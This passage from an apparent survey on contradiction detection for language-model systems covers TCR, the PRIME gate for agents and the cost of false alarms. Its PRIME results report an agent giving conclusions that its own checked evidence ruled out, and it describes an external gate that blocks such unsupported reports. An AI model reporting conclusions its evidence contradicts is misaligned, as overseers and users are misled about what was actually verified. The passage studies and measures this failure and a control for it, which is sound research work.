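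TCR's effect on answers is unclear. Ye and colleagues report that it cut the rate at which misleading passages override correct knowledge by 29.3 percentage points. But their results table, in which lower figures are supposed to be better, gives 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for the plain prompt with Llama 3 8B. As described, TCR compares each passage with the question, not with other passages, so it wouldn't directly detect a conflict between two documents.

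Activation steering likewise changes how a model uses its sources without making it report that they disagree. The conflict-aware abstention score and SuffiCE help a system decide when not to answer, but neither identifies the conflicting sources.

### Controlling what an agent may report

The contradiction gate in the tax study sat outside the model and could block its answers. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) develops a more general gate for agents that check records against a set of requirements. For example, a company might accept a report of a software flaw only if it includes a description and a link to a published security notice.

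PRIME sets the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion before the agent sees any evidence. A separate program records the result of every check and rejects any conclusion that the results don't justify. The program can also direct the agent to further checks that might support a stronger conclusion, and run those checks itself if the agent stops early.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks made from public records, mainly with Qwen2.5 32B. The last column shows the score for conclusions that the records support, and the highest possible score is 59.2.

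| Agent | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Score for supported conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the requirements and its own checked evidence | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| The same agent with the gate | 0% | 30.1 |
| With the gate and directions | 0% | 45.5 |
| With the gate, directions and automatic completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent its evidence did not stop it from reporting conclusions that the evidence ruled out. In 67 cases, it reported a conclusion even though its own record contained a failed check on every possible route to that conclusion. Unsupported conclusions became more common partly because the agent drew conclusions more often when it was shown its evidence. On tasks where some conclusion was justified, it gave one 99% of the time, up from 59%.

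The gate had a perfect record because it applied the same rules and record values as the scoring. It can't correct a wrong rule or a wrong check. On 240 tasks where a language model had to judge some of the evidence from text, the agent reported unsupported conclusions in 4.2% of tasks without the gate and 4.6% with the gate and directions. The rate fell to 0.8% when a second judgement had to agree with the first, but this requirement added 1.2 model calls per task and lowered the score for supported conclusions from 57.5 to 55.1.

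None of these tasks contained conflicting evidence, and the researchers checked how PRIME handles it only in small tests of the software. In Dana's case, the gate would approve an accusation against her if the rule allowed the agent to name anyone whose login appears in the log. It would block the accusation if the rule also required that no other record places the person elsewhere, but somebody has to think of that condition before the agent opens the file.

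### What false alarms cost

As with the tax gate, false flags can outnumber correct ones when contradictions are rare, and someone has to review them all. Suppose a detector finds 80% of contradictions, wrongly flags 5% of consistent inputs, and works on material in which 2% of inputs contain a contradiction. Its precision is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.02}{0.80\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}=\frac{0.016}{0.065}\approx 25\%$$

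Out of 10,000 inputs, 200 contain a contradiction. The detector finds 160 of them, misses 40 and raises 490 false flags. If a person takes ten minutes to review each flag, reviewing all 650 takes 108 hours, or about 41 minutes for every real contradiction found. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Real contradictions found | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
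|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Detector finds every contradiction | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| Detector flags only 1% of consistent inputs | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 20% of inputs contain a contradiction | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

When contradictions are rare, reducing false flags matters far more for a reviewer's workload than finding the last few contradictions. If GPT-4o's rates on ContraDoc held for 10,000 documents, with contradictions in 2% of them, a single prompt would find 153 contradictions and raise about 3,900 false flags. Adding a self-review would find 134 contradictions and cut the false flags to about 1,400.

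Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed contradiction could do. Sante and colleagues argue that in legal review a missed contradiction is a hidden risk, while an extra flag takes only limited time to check. That is reasonable for 13 extra flags across four contracts. With thousands of false alarms, reviewers may dismiss flags without reading them properly and miss the real contradictions anyway. The same detector could be much more useful on disputed insurance claims than on routine paperwork, if contradictions are more common there.
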